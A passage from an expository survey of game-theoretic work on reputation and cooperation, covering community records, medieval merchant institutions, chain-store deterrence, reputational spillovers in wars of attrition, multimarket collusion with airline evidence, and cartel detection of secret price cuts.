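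Showing players more can make cooperation harder. If the sample shows what both sides did in each encounter, Heller and Mohlin find that cooperation is possible only if g < (l + 1)/2. The running example now meets the condition, but a game with g = 2 and l = 2.5 does not, although a sample of the partner's own actions would have been enough to make cooperation possible there. Cooperation is harder because each player sees its sample privately. The target of a punishment does not know what the other player has seen and may well cooperate, so later observers may mistake the punishment for an unprovoked defection. This doesn't happen with Clark's second-order records, because both partners see both records and the target defects too. Heller and Mohlin's best design shows what a player did to cooperators and hides what it did to defectors. With at least two observations of this kind, cooperation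 is possible in every prisoner's dilemma.

### Medieval merchants

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean whose letters survived in a Cairo synagogue. They relied on agents in distant ports, who could easily keep part of the proceeds. In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993), Greif argues that the traders formed a coalition whose members hired one another as agents and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* lists the traders' arrangements among the prominent examples of cooperation. Refusing to hire is a form of exit, so a record of each agent's own conduct would have been enough for this. But in Greif's account, members could also cheat a known cheat without penalty, so the others also had to know whether the victim had cheated before.

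Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reread the evidence and concluded that none of Greif's cases shows such a coalition. They pointed out that the traders used courts and went into business with outsiders. In a reply the same year, Greif maintained that the law played only a marginal part in relations between merchants and their agents. The letters are good evidence that merchants passed on news of how agents behaved, but weaker evidence that this news would have kept agents honest without courts.

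The law merchant was the body of commercial custom that merchants' courts applied. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) model it with traders who never meet the same partner twice, as at the fairs of Champagne. Before trading, a trader can pay a judge to say whether the other party has any unpaid judgments. A trader who made this query and was then cheated can bring a case. The judge can award damages but cannot force anyone to pay. The judge's record lists only unpaid judgments, and nobody will trade honestly with a person who has one.

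To deter cheating, the award must exceed both the gain from cheating and the victim's cost of bringing a case, but be less than the value of future trade. With g = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and a query fee of 0.1 per round, future trade is worth 8.1, so any award between 0.5 and 8.1 deters cheating if it also covers the victim's costs. Because the judge examines the circumstances of each case, a short list of names can separate abuse from retaliation. The judge also gains some power to coerce, since a trader might pay to avoid a false entry. Milgrom and colleagues find that the prospect of losing future fees can keep the judge honest.

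This history is also disputed. In another 2012 article, *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie argue that public authorities, not private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs. If officials could seize a debtor's goods, traders had a reason to pay apart from the record. The model shows that a community might need very little information, but the fairs are doubtful evidence that any community relied on so little.

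### Encounters that leave no record

Contagion works without a record, but only if victims go on to deal with other members. The fifty partners in the opening example deal only with the bargainer, so a partner it coerces has nobody else to turn against.

Where the community keeps records, random gaps are often tolerable. If a defection enters a first-order record with probability r, the expected penalty is rL, and the community can make up for a low r with a larger L. Gaps are more harmful when they affect some kinds of defection more than others. Suppose retaliation is always recorded but coercion only half the time, perhaps because victims who give in to a threat have little evidence of it. The conditions become L/2 > g and L < l, so l must be more than twice g. A game with g = 0.5 and l = 0.6 then no longer permits cooperation.

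*Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) studies a record in which bad marks sometimes vanish. Players are either honest or strategic. Each has two encounters, and defecting against a cooperator in the first leaves a mark that only the second partner sees. In the model, if exploiting a cooperator yields a payoff of 1.5 instead of 1 and 60% of players are honest, every strategic newcomer still cooperates with unmarked partners when a fifth of the marks vanish, but none does when half vanish.

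As with the unobserved partners in the opening example, no penalty deters a player who knows in advance that an encounter will go unrecorded. Second-order records and larger samples don't help, because none of the encounters they cover will show any cheating. The law merchant's list has a similar gap because it depends on victims bringing cases. If a cheat scares victims out of suing, later traders who pay for a query will be told that the cheat has no unpaid judgments.

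## Keeping one reputation across several disputes at once

A record of harsh conduct can help a player, unlike in the cases discussed so far. Opponents who have watched the player carry out a threat that also hurt the player may give in to the next one. Economists first modelled this kind of reputation with a chain store that wants to keep rivals out of its markets.

### The chain store

A store has a monopoly in each of fifty towns. Each town has one possible rival, and the rivals decide in turn whether to enter. If the rival stays out, it earns 0 and the store earns *a*, which is more than 1. If the rival enters and the store shares the market, the rival earns 0.5 and the store earns 0. If the store starts a price war instead, the rival loses 0.5 and the store loses 1.

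The economist Reinhard Selten showed that if everyone is certain of these payoffs, the store never fights, even though fighting the first few rivals would seem to scare off the rest. In the last town, the store has no later rivals to scare, so it will share the market, and the last rival enters. A price war in the forty-ninth town cannot change that, so the store shares there too. The same argument applies to each earlier town, so all fifty rivals enter.

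Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the paradox by making the rivals slightly unsure what type of store they face. In their example, rivals believe there is a 10% chance that the store is a commitment type, which always fights because it enjoys price wars. Every rival also sees what happened in earlier towns. If the store shares a market even once, it reveals that it is ordinary, and all later rivals enter. An ordinary store would therefore fight early rivals to keep later ones unsure. Rivals expect this, and the first 47 stay out. The forty-eighth enters because, with so few towns left, an ordinary store would fight only a third of the time.

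This result depends on rivals seeing what the store does in other towns. If each rival knew only about its own town, an ordinary store would always share the market, since a price war would cost it 1 and deter no other rival. A rival that entered could expect 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4, so all fifty would enter. The ordinary store would then earn nothing, compared with 47a when everyone can watch.

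Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar results with a different model of the rivals' doubt. A price war can be worthwhile even if it neither drives the rival out nor recovers its cost in that market, as long as it deters others. With only one possible rival, the threat of a price war is not credible, because once that rival has entered, sharing the market is more profitable than fighting. As the doubt becomes very small, price wars almost never happen, but the fear of them still keeps some rivals out, so a lack of visible price wars is poor evidence that nobody fears one.

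This also makes the theory hard to test. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that price wars with Maxwell House may have persuaded Procter & Gamble not to bring its Folger's coffee to New York City, but they admit that the motive for price cuts is hard to establish in another of their cases, ocean shipping. Wilson (1987), in *Deterrence in Oligopolistic Competition*, notes that Isaac and Smith found no predatory pricing in an experiment whose conditions should have favoured it.

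### Facing everyone at the same time

The chain store meets its rivals one after another, so later rivals can learn from earlier fights. In *Reputation in the Simultaneous Play of Multiple Opponents*, Fudenberg and Kreps let one incumbent face many entrants at once. Each entrant competes only with the incumbent but watches all the contests. As the number of entrants grows, the incumbent's reputation still dominates play under some conditions, but under others the effect is dramatically different. They also find that the incumbent does not necessarily prefer entrants to see all the contests rather than only their own, whether the entrants come in sequence or all at once.

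A footnote in *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) explains that Fudenberg and Kreps hold opponents' initial beliefs about the incumbent fixed and change only what those opponents can see. Comparing a game that has commitment types with one that has none would mix the effect of being watched with the effect of opponents' doubt about the incumbent's type, which can matter even in a single contest.

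### A war of attrition between two players

A recent paper makes the same comparison for one player in two disputes. It builds on Abreu and Gul's 2000 model of a single dispute. Two players have a surplus of 1 to divide, and neither gets anything until one concedes. The one who concedes gets 0.25, and the other gets the winner's share, α = 0.75. Each player may be a commitment type that never concedes, and a player's reputation is the probability that others assign to this. An ordinary player can concede at any time.

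Suppose players discount the future at r = 10% a month. An ordinary player could have 0.25 now by conceding, so waiting costs it 0.025 a month. If the other side concedes, the player gains an extra 0.5. It is therefore willing to wait only if the other side concedes at a rate of 5% a month. In general, the rate is

λ = r(1−α)/(2α−1).

Both players concede at this rate, and the longer a player holds out, the more likely it is to be a commitment type. Both reputations grow by 5% a month and have to reach certainty at the same moment, because an ordinary player who knew that its opponent would never yield would give up at once. If one player starts with a weaker reputation, it has to catch up at the start. It does this by conceding immediately with probability

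1 − (weaker reputation)/(stronger reputation).

If the weaker player does not concede immediately, its reputation jumps to the level of its opponent's. The weaker player can expect 0.25 from the dispute. The stronger player can expect 0.25 plus 0.5 times the probability of an immediate concession, so a player benefits from a reputation for toughness.

### One player in two disputes

Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, study a central player in two such disputes at once, against opponents A and B, who have no dispute with each other. The central player has a global type, meaning it is either a commitment type in both disputes or an ordinary player in both. Suppose the two disputes are worth the same, and the probability of being a commitment type is 0.4 for A, 0.2 for the central player and 0.1 for B.

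When the disputes are isolated, A and B each see only their own. The centre is weaker than A, so it concedes to A at once with probability 1 − 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The centre expects 0.25 from this dispute, and A expects 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The centre is stronger than B, so B concedes at once with probability 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The centre expects 0.5 from this dispute, and B expects 0.25. Across both disputes, the centre expects 0.75.

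If everyone sees every concession, conceding to A shows B that the centre is an ordinary player, because a commitment type would never concede. B may still be a commitment type, and an ordinary B will not yield to an opponent who is about to yield. The centre therefore gains nothing by prolonging the dispute with B and concedes immediately, so in effect it can only hold out against both or concede to both.

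This means B has to concede faster. The centre would collect 0.25 from each dispute by giving in, so waiting now costs it 0.05 a month, twice as much as in either dispute alone. A is not conceding yet, for reasons explained below, so only a concession by B can reward the centre for waiting. That concession is still worth an extra 0.5, because the centre would get 0.75 from B instead of 0.25 and could still expect 0.25 from A. B must therefore concede at 10% a month to keep the centre from giving in.

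A does better to wait, because if B concedes, the centre will still be weaker than A and may give in to A at once. Meanwhile, B's reputation grows by 10% a month and the centre's by 5%, so after about 14 months both have caught up with A's at 0.4, B's from 0.1 and the centre's from 0.2. From then on, all three concede at 5% a month until, after about 32 months in all, only commitment types are left.

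The ordinary players' expected payoffs are as follows.

| Player | Initial reputation | In isolation | In public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Centre | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the disputes are public, the centre gets the same payoff as it would by conceding to both opponents at the start. When they were isolated, it earned 0.25 more because B, the weaker player, gave in immediately half the time. B no longer needs to do this because its reputation now grows fast enough to catch up with A's at the same time as the centre's does.

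A's expected payoff after discounting is about 0.327, the sum of three cases. Before A starts conceding, there is a 29% chance that the centre gives in first, which gives A 0.75 and contributes about 0.145 to the total. There is a 58% chance that B gives in first, and the centre then concedes to A immediately with a probability that starts at 50% and shrinks to zero over the 14 months. This case contributes about 0.173. In the remaining 12.5% of cases nobody gives in, and A can expect only 0.25 from then on, which contributes about 0.008. If A's dispute were the only one, half of A's opponents would have conceded on the first day.

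Nobody gains from publicity in this example. Each of the two disputes has an even chance of ending immediately when it is isolated, but not when it is public, and the added delay leaves the players worse off.

### When publicity changes the outcome

Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser prove that publicity affects payoffs only if one outside opponent has a stronger reputation than everyone else. If the centre is at least as tough as both opponents, or if the two opponents tie for toughest, the weaker players can all catch up in reputation at the start, and everyone expects the same payoff as if each dispute were isolated. Publicity never helps the centre in this model.

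If the centre is the weakest of the three, its total does not change, but its opponents' payoffs do. Suppose B's reputation is 0.2 and the centre's is 0.1. The centre has to catch up with A, and any concession it makes to A also goes to B. B's payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.57, while A's falls from 0.625 to 0.585. The centre loses only when its reputation lies between those of its two opponents, as in the main example, because in public it cannot be weak with A and strong with B, as it could in isolation.

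The relative size of the disputes also affects who concedes at the start. If the dispute with A is worth three times as much as the dispute with B, B has to concede even faster to keep the centre waiting. B's reputation would then overtake the centre's, so the centre has to concede to both at the start with a probability of 29%. B's payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.40. The centre still loses 0.25, since that was all it could earn from being tougher than B. If A's dispute is worth half as much as B's, B still makes some immediate concessions and the centre loses about 0.10. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser suggest that, for this reason, small creditors may get good terms from a government in default when it has a larger dispute with other creditors. They offer this as an illustration and do not test it.

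The payoffs in the table would be the same if commitment types were rare, with reputations of 0.4%, 0.2% and 0.1%, because only the ratios matter. Adding a third opponent does not help the centre either, at least in the one case that Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser solve numerically, where the centre's payoff falls from 0.952 to 0.900. The weakest opponent gains, and the other two lose.

In another version of the model, the dispute with B begins only after the one with A has ended. Suppose all three players start with a reputation of 0.2 and the stakes are equal. The centre would still lose both disputes by conceding, but only A can concede to it for now, so A has to concede faster than the usual 5% a month. A's reputation then grows faster than the centre's, so the centre has to compensate by conceding at the start with a probability of 29%. A's payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.39, although A is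 no tougher than the others.

The most questionable assumption is that the centre has a global type, meaning the same type in every dispute. A concession to A matters to B only because B takes it as evidence of how the centre will treat B. If the centre could be immovable on one issue and flexible on another, B would learn less from the concession. Downs and Jones make a similar argument about states and their treaties. A global type is more plausible where a single person or rule controls every dispute, or where the negotiators are copies of one AI model.

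Observed behaviour also fits the underlying model only roughly. According to Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, a laboratory test of Abreu and Gul's game by Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer found that subjects responded to the possibility of stubborn opponents, but made more aggressive demands and had longer conflicts than the theory predicts.

### When a tough player wants an audience

Publicity helps the chain store, but it doesn't help the centre and may hurt it. One reason is that when the store fights in one town, rivals elsewhere have yet to decide whether to enter, whereas the centre's disputes are all under way. An ordinary centre gives in to both opponents at once or to neither, so holding out against two proves no more than holding out against one. Publicity therefore makes a concession more damaging, while the centre's reputation still grows at 5% a month, the same rate as in isolation.

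Another reason is that the two players want different things from their audience. The store profits when frightened rivals stay away, whereas the bargainer with fifty partners loses 9 in future payoffs for each partner that leaves. But some partners who hear of a threat may stay and become more compliant. If each partner who stays gives up an extra 1 in total, the bargainer gains from being seen as long as fewer than one in ten of those who hear of the threat leave. Publicity restrains a coercer when its partners have somewhere else to go, and otherwise may encourage it.

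Secrecy removes both effects. The bargainer can coerce one partner without the others seeing, but then the coercion intimidates nobody else. If carrying out a threat would lose the bargainer more than it could recover from the victim, the threat makes sense only as a demonstration to others, so a chain store in an isolated market never fights. Secrecy should therefore lead to more coercion that is profitable against the victim alone and less that is meant as an example. A player can still build a reputation for toughness in private, as players do in Abreu and Gul's model, but only with its current opponent.

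Whether a challenger benefits from demonstrating strength also depends on its opponents. Catepillán, Figueroa and Lemus (2025), in *Signaling in dynamic contests with heterogeneous rivals*, study a challenger who privately knows whether it is strong or weak and must compete with two rivals. If it faces them one at a time, the second sees who won the first contest. If it faces them together, neither learns anything from the other's contest. A weak challenger whose second rival is also weak wants to look strong, so it puts extra effort into winning the first contest. A strong first rival responds by fighting harder, and the challenger loses more from this than it gains later. The challenger therefore prefers to face the rivals together and reveal nothing when they differ in strength. When both are weak, the first is discouraged too, and revealing information can benefit the challenger.

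A reputation for toughness is also worth less if others have one. In Barbieri and Serena's *All-in Fighting*, a model of repeated battles, ordinary players fight with full force early on so that later rivals will think they always do. An ordinary player can expect a positive payoff only if it alone has such a reputation. In *Competition, Reputation, and Market Power*, a patient dominant player can exploit a reputation against a single opponent, but facing several long-lived opponents can severely limit or even prevent this.

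Publicity is especially dangerous for a player whose good conduct can look bad. Ely and colleagues discuss an example from earlier work by Ely and Välimäki, in which each motorist visits a car mechanic once and sees which repairs earlier customers received, but not which ones they needed. Some mechanics replace every engine, whether or not it needs replacing. After a run of cars that needed new engines, an honest mechanic knows that one more replacement would drive away all future customers, and so gives the next car a tune-up even if its engine is ruined. Motorists foresee this and stop coming. If they knew nothing about earlier repairs, the honest mechanic could do the right repair each time. The bargainer would face a similar problem if its partners could mistake ordinary hard bargaining for coercion.

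A player would prefer to publicise its victories and hide its concessions. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser examine a partial version of this, in which outsiders see that a dispute has ended but not who gave in. If all three players start with a reputation of 0.2 and the stakes are equal, the centre expects a total payoff of 0.5 and each opponent expects 0.25, whether everything is public or everything is private. When only the settlement is visible, A has to allow for the centre having yielded to B, even if B was the one who yielded. The centre then looks weaker to A and may have to concede immediately.

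Because A and B can each hope to profit from the other's settlement, they are willing to wait even if the centre concedes more slowly than 5% a month. But the centre's reputation then grows more slowly than theirs, so it has to begin by conceding to both with a probability of about 35%. Its opponents' payoffs rise to 0.42 each, while the centre still gets 0.5. A centre with a starting reputation of 0.21 would also get 0.5, although it could have expected about 0.55 if the disputes were isolated or fully visible. Concealing who gave in therefore hurts a centre that is slightly tougher than its opponents. To avoid this, it would have to hide the settlement itself, as states do with some of their concessions.

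## Linking relationships so that one breach costs them all

The centre's two disputes affected each other because a concession to A revealed the centre's type to B. Players can also link relationships when everyone's type is known. Two players who deal with each other in several places can have an understanding, perhaps unspoken, that cheating in one place ends cooperation in all.

Economists have studied this mainly among firms that compete with each other in several markets, a situation they call multimarket contact. Areeda and Turner (1979), in *Conglomerate Mergers*, warned that such firms may avoid aggressive price cuts because they face retaliation in more than one market. Prices can then stay high without any explicit agreement, which is known as tacit collusion. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out when this wider retaliation makes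 a difference. Collusion is bad for customers, but the same reasoning applies to any restraint that depends on future dealings.

### Adding up the constraints

Two firms sell cement in a northern and a southern market. In each market, a firm can keep to a high price or make a one-off gain by undercutting its rival. Let the discount factor δ = 0.5. Then δ/(1−δ) = 1, so all future periods together count as much as the present one. Each market is worth 2 per period to each firm, so losing one costs the firm 2. The gain from undercutting is 1 in the north and 3 in the south.

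If the firms treat the markets separately, the incentive constraints are

north: 1 ≤ 2, which holds

south: 3 ≤ 2, which fails.

The firms can collude only in the north. If undercutting anywhere ends collusion everywhere, a firm that cheats may as well cheat in both markets, and the constraint becomes

1 + 3 ≤ 2 + 2.

This just holds, because the north had 1 more than it needed and the south was 1 short. Pooling the two constraints therefore lets the firms collude in both places.

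Pooling two identical markets achieves nothing. With two southern markets, the condition is 6 ≤ 4, which fails just as 3 ≤ 2 does, and with two northern markets, the condition already holds without pooling. This is the irrelevance result from the first section. Bernheim and Whinston found that contact can help when firms differ or when markets differ, for instance in the number of competitors or in how fast they grow. Firms may then shift some market power from one market to another. *Market Power and Multimarket Contact* (Fernández and Marín, 1998) reports evidence of this among Spanish hotels.

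Linking markets combines each firm's own constraints, but one firm's slack cannot offset another's temptation to cheat. Suppose each firm would lose a total of 4 if collusion ended in both markets. If firm A gains 1 from undercutting in the north and 3 in the south, and firm B gains 3 in the north and 1 in the south, neither market can sustain collusion alone. Linking them can sustain it, because each firm's total gain of 4 does not exceed its loss. If A instead gains 3 in each market and B gains 1 in each, A cheats even when the markets are linked, because its total gain of 6 exceeds its loss of 4. Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2021), in *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition*, studied two firms that lead the Israeli markets for both packaged hummus and instant coffee. They estimated that linking the two markets could raise prices only slightly,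 possibly because the firms do not have their advantages in different markets.

The irrelevance result also assumes that a firm values each extra unit of profit equally. Spagnolo (1999) argues in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* that taxes and managers' pay often make each extra unit worth less than the one before. The gain from cheating in every market at once is then worth less than the sum of the gains from cheating in each market alone, so multimarket contact helps firms collude even when the markets are identical.

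### Two partners instead of one

The cement firms have no trouble coordinating the punishment, because the rival that is harmed in the south is the same firm that retaliates in the north. Suppose instead that a bargainer has one partner in the north and a different one in the south, with the same payoffs. Cheating the southern partner gains the bargainer 3 but ends a relationship worth 2, so the bargainer will refrain only if the northern partner is likely to leave too.

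For one breach to end both relationships, the northern partner has to learn that the bargainer cheated the southern one. If it learns with probability q and then leaves, the bargainer's expected loss is 2 + 2q. Cheating the southern partner gains the bargainer 3, so q must be at least one half to deter it. The news also has to arrive quickly. If it arrives one period late, the bargainer loses 1 instead of 2 when the northern partner leaves, for a total loss of 3. That equals the gain from cheating the southern partner, but the bargainer can also gain 0.5 by cheating the northern partner just before it leaves, which makes cheating both profitable.

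The northern partner must also be willing to leave, but it may have no reason to. Its own constraint, 1 ≤ 2, holds on its own, so the bargainer could go on treating it well. Lippert and Spagnolo (2004), in *Networks of Relations*, found that relationships that can survive alone may undermine a larger network, because the people in them will not give them up to punish someone for cheating others. Temporary punishments can overcome this problem.

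Forgiveness also affects whether partners tell others about a breach. If one breach sets off a permanent collapse of cooperation, a partner who hears of it gains nothing by passing on the news. Telling others can be worthwhile when only the cheat suffers and the rest of the network keeps cooperating.

A partner has a better reason to leave if it expects to be cheated next. Rasmusen (2012), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, studies a firm that sells two products under one brand. Profits from the first product can guarantee the quality of the second, but only if buyers who see the firm lower the quality of one expect it to do the same with the other. Rasmusen calls these "umbrella beliefs" and concedes that the standard ways of ruling out implausible equilibria do not justify them. Such beliefs can be self-fulfilling, since a firm has no reason to maintain quality once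 its buyers have left. But it would be just as consistent for buyers to judge each product separately.

Levin (2002), in *Multilateral Contracting and the Employment Relationship*, applies the same idea to an employer that promises bonuses no court would enforce. If all workers withdraw their effort when the employer cheats any of them, the promises are credible when

(δ/(1−δ)) × (total surplus from employment) ≥ (total cost of the workers' effort).

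If workers react only to their own treatment, and their outputs are independent of one another, a separate constraint of this form must hold for each worker. Levin points out that the single constraint requires workers to see how the employer treats their colleagues and to regard a breach as a threat to themselves.

Linking relationships is a disadvantage when circumstances change. Hewlett-Packard and IBM, long known for job security, faced widespread discontent when they had to lay off workers in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and both then relied more on temporary staff. Microsoft kept thousands of temporary workers apart from its regular employees, although many stayed for years and worked on the same projects. It gave them badges of a different colour and did not invite them to the company picnic. Levin interprets this as a way of keeping the two groups' expectations separate, so that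 ending one group's jobs would not damage relations with the other.

Linking can also support cooperation among players who have no partner in common. Suppose three players form a ring, and each gains 1 by cheating the neighbour on the left and 3 by cheating the neighbour on the right, while every relationship is worth 2 to each side. No pair could cooperate alone. But if everyone sees everything and one breach ends all cooperation, each player weighs a gain of 4 against a loss of 4, so no one gains by cheating. If the ring is cut open into a line, the player at one end has only the more tempting relationship left and cheats, which puts the next player in the same position. Lippert and Spagnolo use this kind of unravelling to explain why sociologists think it matters that social networks are closed.

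### Many noisy markets as one test

Suppose now that the two firms can no longer see cheating clearly, only whether sales in a market were good or poor. Sales are poor 20% of the time when both keep to the agreed price and 60% of the time when either undercuts it. A firm gains 1 by undercutting and loses 2 if collusion in that market ends. Even if every poor result ended collusion for good, undercutting would raise the risk of that loss by only 40 percentage points, for an expected loss of 0.8. This is less than the gain of 1, so collusion in a single market fails.

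With 100 such markets, honest firms get about 20 poor results per period, typically varying by about 4 by chance. If collusion ends everywhere when 28 or more markets have poor results, honest firms will trigger this in about 3% of periods, while a firm that undercuts everywhere will produce about 60 poor results and almost certainly trigger it. Undercutting in just one market raises the risk by only 0.8 percentage points, but the 100 markets at stake are together worth 200, so the expected loss is about 1.6, which exceeds the gain.

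Matsushima (2001), in *Multimarket contact, imperfect monitoring, and implicit collusion*, proved a general result of this kind. In a single market with imperfect monitoring, firms cannot collude with full efficiency, however long their relationship lasts. If they meet in enough markets, they can come close, and they need hardly more patience than under perfect monitoring. A hundred markets give them a large sample in one period, which averages out errors. Judging a partner over a block of 1,000 rounds, as in the second section, also averages out errors, but players have to wait for the evidence.

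Kobayashi and Ohta (2012), in *Optimal collusion under imperfect monitoring in multimarket contact*, calculate the loss from mistaken punishments when two firms see good or bad public signals. In the best symmetric equilibrium they study, the total loss across all markets equals the loss the most tempting market would have by itself, so the loss per market shrinks as the number of markets grows.

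With few markets, careless linking can do harm. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, gives an example with two markets, each with a one-in-four chance of a bad shock. If the firms treat them separately, collusion breaks down in both with probability 1/16. If a shock in either market ends collusion in both, that probability rises to 7/16. Under a more careful scheme, punishment is lenient after one bad result and harsh after two. But if bad results are rare, a firm can cheat in one market and count on a good result in the other to save it from the harsh punishment. Thomas concludes that linking two noisy markets raises profits only if there is enough noise.

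These results assume that both firms see the same signals. *Repeated Multimarket Contact with Private Monitoring* presents the first belief-free strategies for private signals under which meeting in several markets makes collusion more profitable per market.

### Evidence from airlines

Airlines are a good test because the same few companies meet on hundreds of routes. Evans and Kessides (1994), in *Living by the "Golden Rule"*, examined fares on the 1,000 largest US city-pair routes. They counted the routes that each pair of airlines shared, then averaged these counts across the airlines on each route. Fares were higher on routes whose airlines met often elsewhere. Industry experts had described a "golden rule" by which an airline avoids starting a fare war on one route for fear that its rivals might retaliate on others.

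Some routes are expensive for reasons unrelated to contact, such as a high share of business travellers. Evans and Kessides therefore looked at how fares changed with contact on the same route over time. By their estimate, an increase in contact from the 25th to the 75th percentile raises fares by about 5%. But this comparison can't rule out other causes that change over time. If demand on a route grows, fares may rise just as another large airline enters, so contact increases too but isn't the cause of the higher fares.

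Ciliberto and Williams (2014), in *Does multimarket contact facilitate tacit collusion?*, addressed this with data on airport gates. An airline with more gates at an airport is more likely to serve routes from it, but gate leases often last for decades, so they can't be adjusted for a temporary rise in demand. The 2012 version of the study covers 17 airlines on 6,366 routes from 2006 to 2008. They first repeated the earlier method on the 1,000 largest routes and found an effect on fares of about 3%. Across all routes, the same method gave a negative effect, because it counts routes with only one airline as having no contact, and fares on those routes tend to be high. When those routes were excluded, the effect was positive but below 1%. With the gate data, the effect was between 6.5% and 8.5%.

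They also estimated how much weight an airline gives to a rival's profits when it sets fares, from 0 for ordinary competition to 1 for full collusion. The weight was 0.86 for American and Delta, which met on 855 routes, and 0.06 for American and JetBlue, which met on 84. Airlines that met on more routes also charged fares that were closer together and varied less over time, as theories of collusion predict.

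This is reasonable evidence that contact softens competition, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In the model, the weight depends only on contact. The airlines that meet most are mostly the large, long-established ones, so any other reason they have to compete less hard with each other would look like an effect of contact. Control of gates may also raise fares directly by keeping competitors out. Costs are hard to separate from collusion too. The fares imply a median cost of $106 per passenger if Ciliberto and Williams assume ordinary competition, but $61 if they assume full collusion. *The Competitive Effect of Multimarket Contact* (Arie, Markovich and Varela, 2012) shows that a change in contact can alter a firm's output in a market by as much as 50% through competition alone.

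Unlike many partners, airlines can also look up their rivals' fares on every route, and the airline that loses from a fare cut can retaliate itself. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of whether a northern partner would punish the mistreatment of a southern one.

### Separating the constraints again

Reputation segmentation undoes the pooling. If the bargainer can hide how it treats the southern partner, 4 ≤ 4 splits back into 1 ≤ 2 in the north, which holds, and 3 ≤ 2 in the south, which fails, so the bargainer stays honest in the north and cheats in the south. A cartel member that conceals its sales in one region does much the same. The partners most at risk are those whom it is most profitable to cheat relative to the value of their future trade, because slack in other relationships had protected them.

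Identical relationships do not depend on slack in one another, but separating them still matters if chances to cheat come one at a time, as in the first section.

Segmentation also splits the evidence among partners. A hundred partners who each see one noisy result could pool their results and run a test like the one for 100 markets, but a single partner with a poor result can't tell cheating from bad luck.

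Microsoft's temporary workers could see from their badges that the company had made them a different promise from the one it made its permanent employees. But if a bargainer secretly separates its dealings with a northern and a southern partner, the southern partner may keep trusting it in the mistaken belief that the northern partner would still punish a breach against the south.

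## Secret price cuts in cartels

Some of the best evidence of this kind of hidden disloyalty comes from cartels that authorities have broken up, because these cases leave behind documents and testimony. In a cartel, competing firms agree to keep prices high. Each member can gain by secretly giving one customer a discount while charging everyone else the agreed price. It then takes business from the other members while appearing to keep the agreement.

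### How a cartel notices a discount

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that a cartel's main problem is information. Every member would profit from a price cut that the others failed to notice, so the agreement lasts only if members can detect cuts. Customers are unreliable sources because they have reason to hide real discounts, which rivals force the seller to withdraw once revealed, and some buyers invent discounts to see whether another seller will match them.

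The risk of discovery grows with the number of customers who get a discount. If each discount has a 1% chance of reaching a rival, a seller that gives 100 of them has a 63% chance of discovery, and a seller that gives 1,000 is almost certain to be discovered. A discount for one large chain store is therefore much safer than discounts for hundreds of small shops. Stigler predicted that cartels would hold their prices against small buyers while members secretly undercut one another for large ones. A survey of American steel prices in 1939 fits this prediction. Very large buyers got bigger reductions from the list price than small ones, and one very large buyer refused to disclose what it paid, to protect its suppliers.

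Unlike most large buyers, governments often open sealed bids in public, so a firm cannot undercut the others without them finding out. Stigler expected collusion to work best against buyers who accurately report the prices they are offered.

In other markets, a firm has to infer a rival's discount from the customers it loses, though some customers leave for other reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the firm to a gambler who loses more often than expected and has to decide whether the die is loaded. Stigler worked out how much business a price-cutter could take before its rivals became suspicious. With ten firms, 100 customers and a 90% chance that a customer stays with its usual supplier, a firm could raise its sales by about 5% at the expense of each rival, or about 50% in all. If the nine rivals pooled their information, the limit would fall to about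 29%. However, Stigler noted that one of the firms sharing information might itself be cutting prices.

### One market price or separate sales figures

Stigler assumed that rivals would match a price cut once they found it. Green and Porter modelled punishment more explicitly in *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information* (1982, journal version 1984). Their firms choose output in secret but all see the same market price, which falls if a member overproduces or if demand is weak. Whenever the price drops below a set level, every firm expands its output for a fixed time, then returns to colluding. If weak demand alone triggers a price war in one month of collusion in ten, and each war lasts five months, the firms spend a third of their time at war although nobody ever cheats. They have to fight these wars because otherwise a cheat could blame weak demand.

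When all firms see the same market price, they all know when a price war has begun. In the usual reading of Stigler, each firm sees only its own sales, which makes a joint punishment hard to start. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) instead read Stigler as describing secret prices but public sales figures, which would make coordination easier.

A laboratory experiment, *Collusion with secret price cuts*, found less collusion when players had imperfect information, as the theory predicts. But the players mostly seemed to settle into ordinary competition instead of colluding and punishing suspected cheats.

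### What a permanent price cut earns

Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, extend an argument they first made in 2016 about two firms in the position Stigler described. They ask how much firms of a given patience can earn if they never talk, and whether talking would let them earn more.

The prisoner's dilemma from the second section can serve as a pricing game. Each firm earns 1 a month if both charge the high price and 0 if both charge the low price. A firm that cuts its price alone earns 1.5, and its rival loses 0.5. The discount factor is δ = 0.9. Sales are so erratic that a price cut by firm A changes the probability of any particular pattern in firm B's monthly sales by at most 2 percentage points.

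Suppose the firms do not talk, and A secretly cuts its price for good. B can react only to its own sales. After one month, there is at most a 2% chance that the cut has changed what B does, after two months at most 4%, and so on. A change in B's behaviour costs A no more than 1.5 in any month. Averaged over the whole game, with later months discounted, B's reaction therefore costs A at most

0.02 × (δ/(1−δ)) × 1.5 = 0.27 a month.

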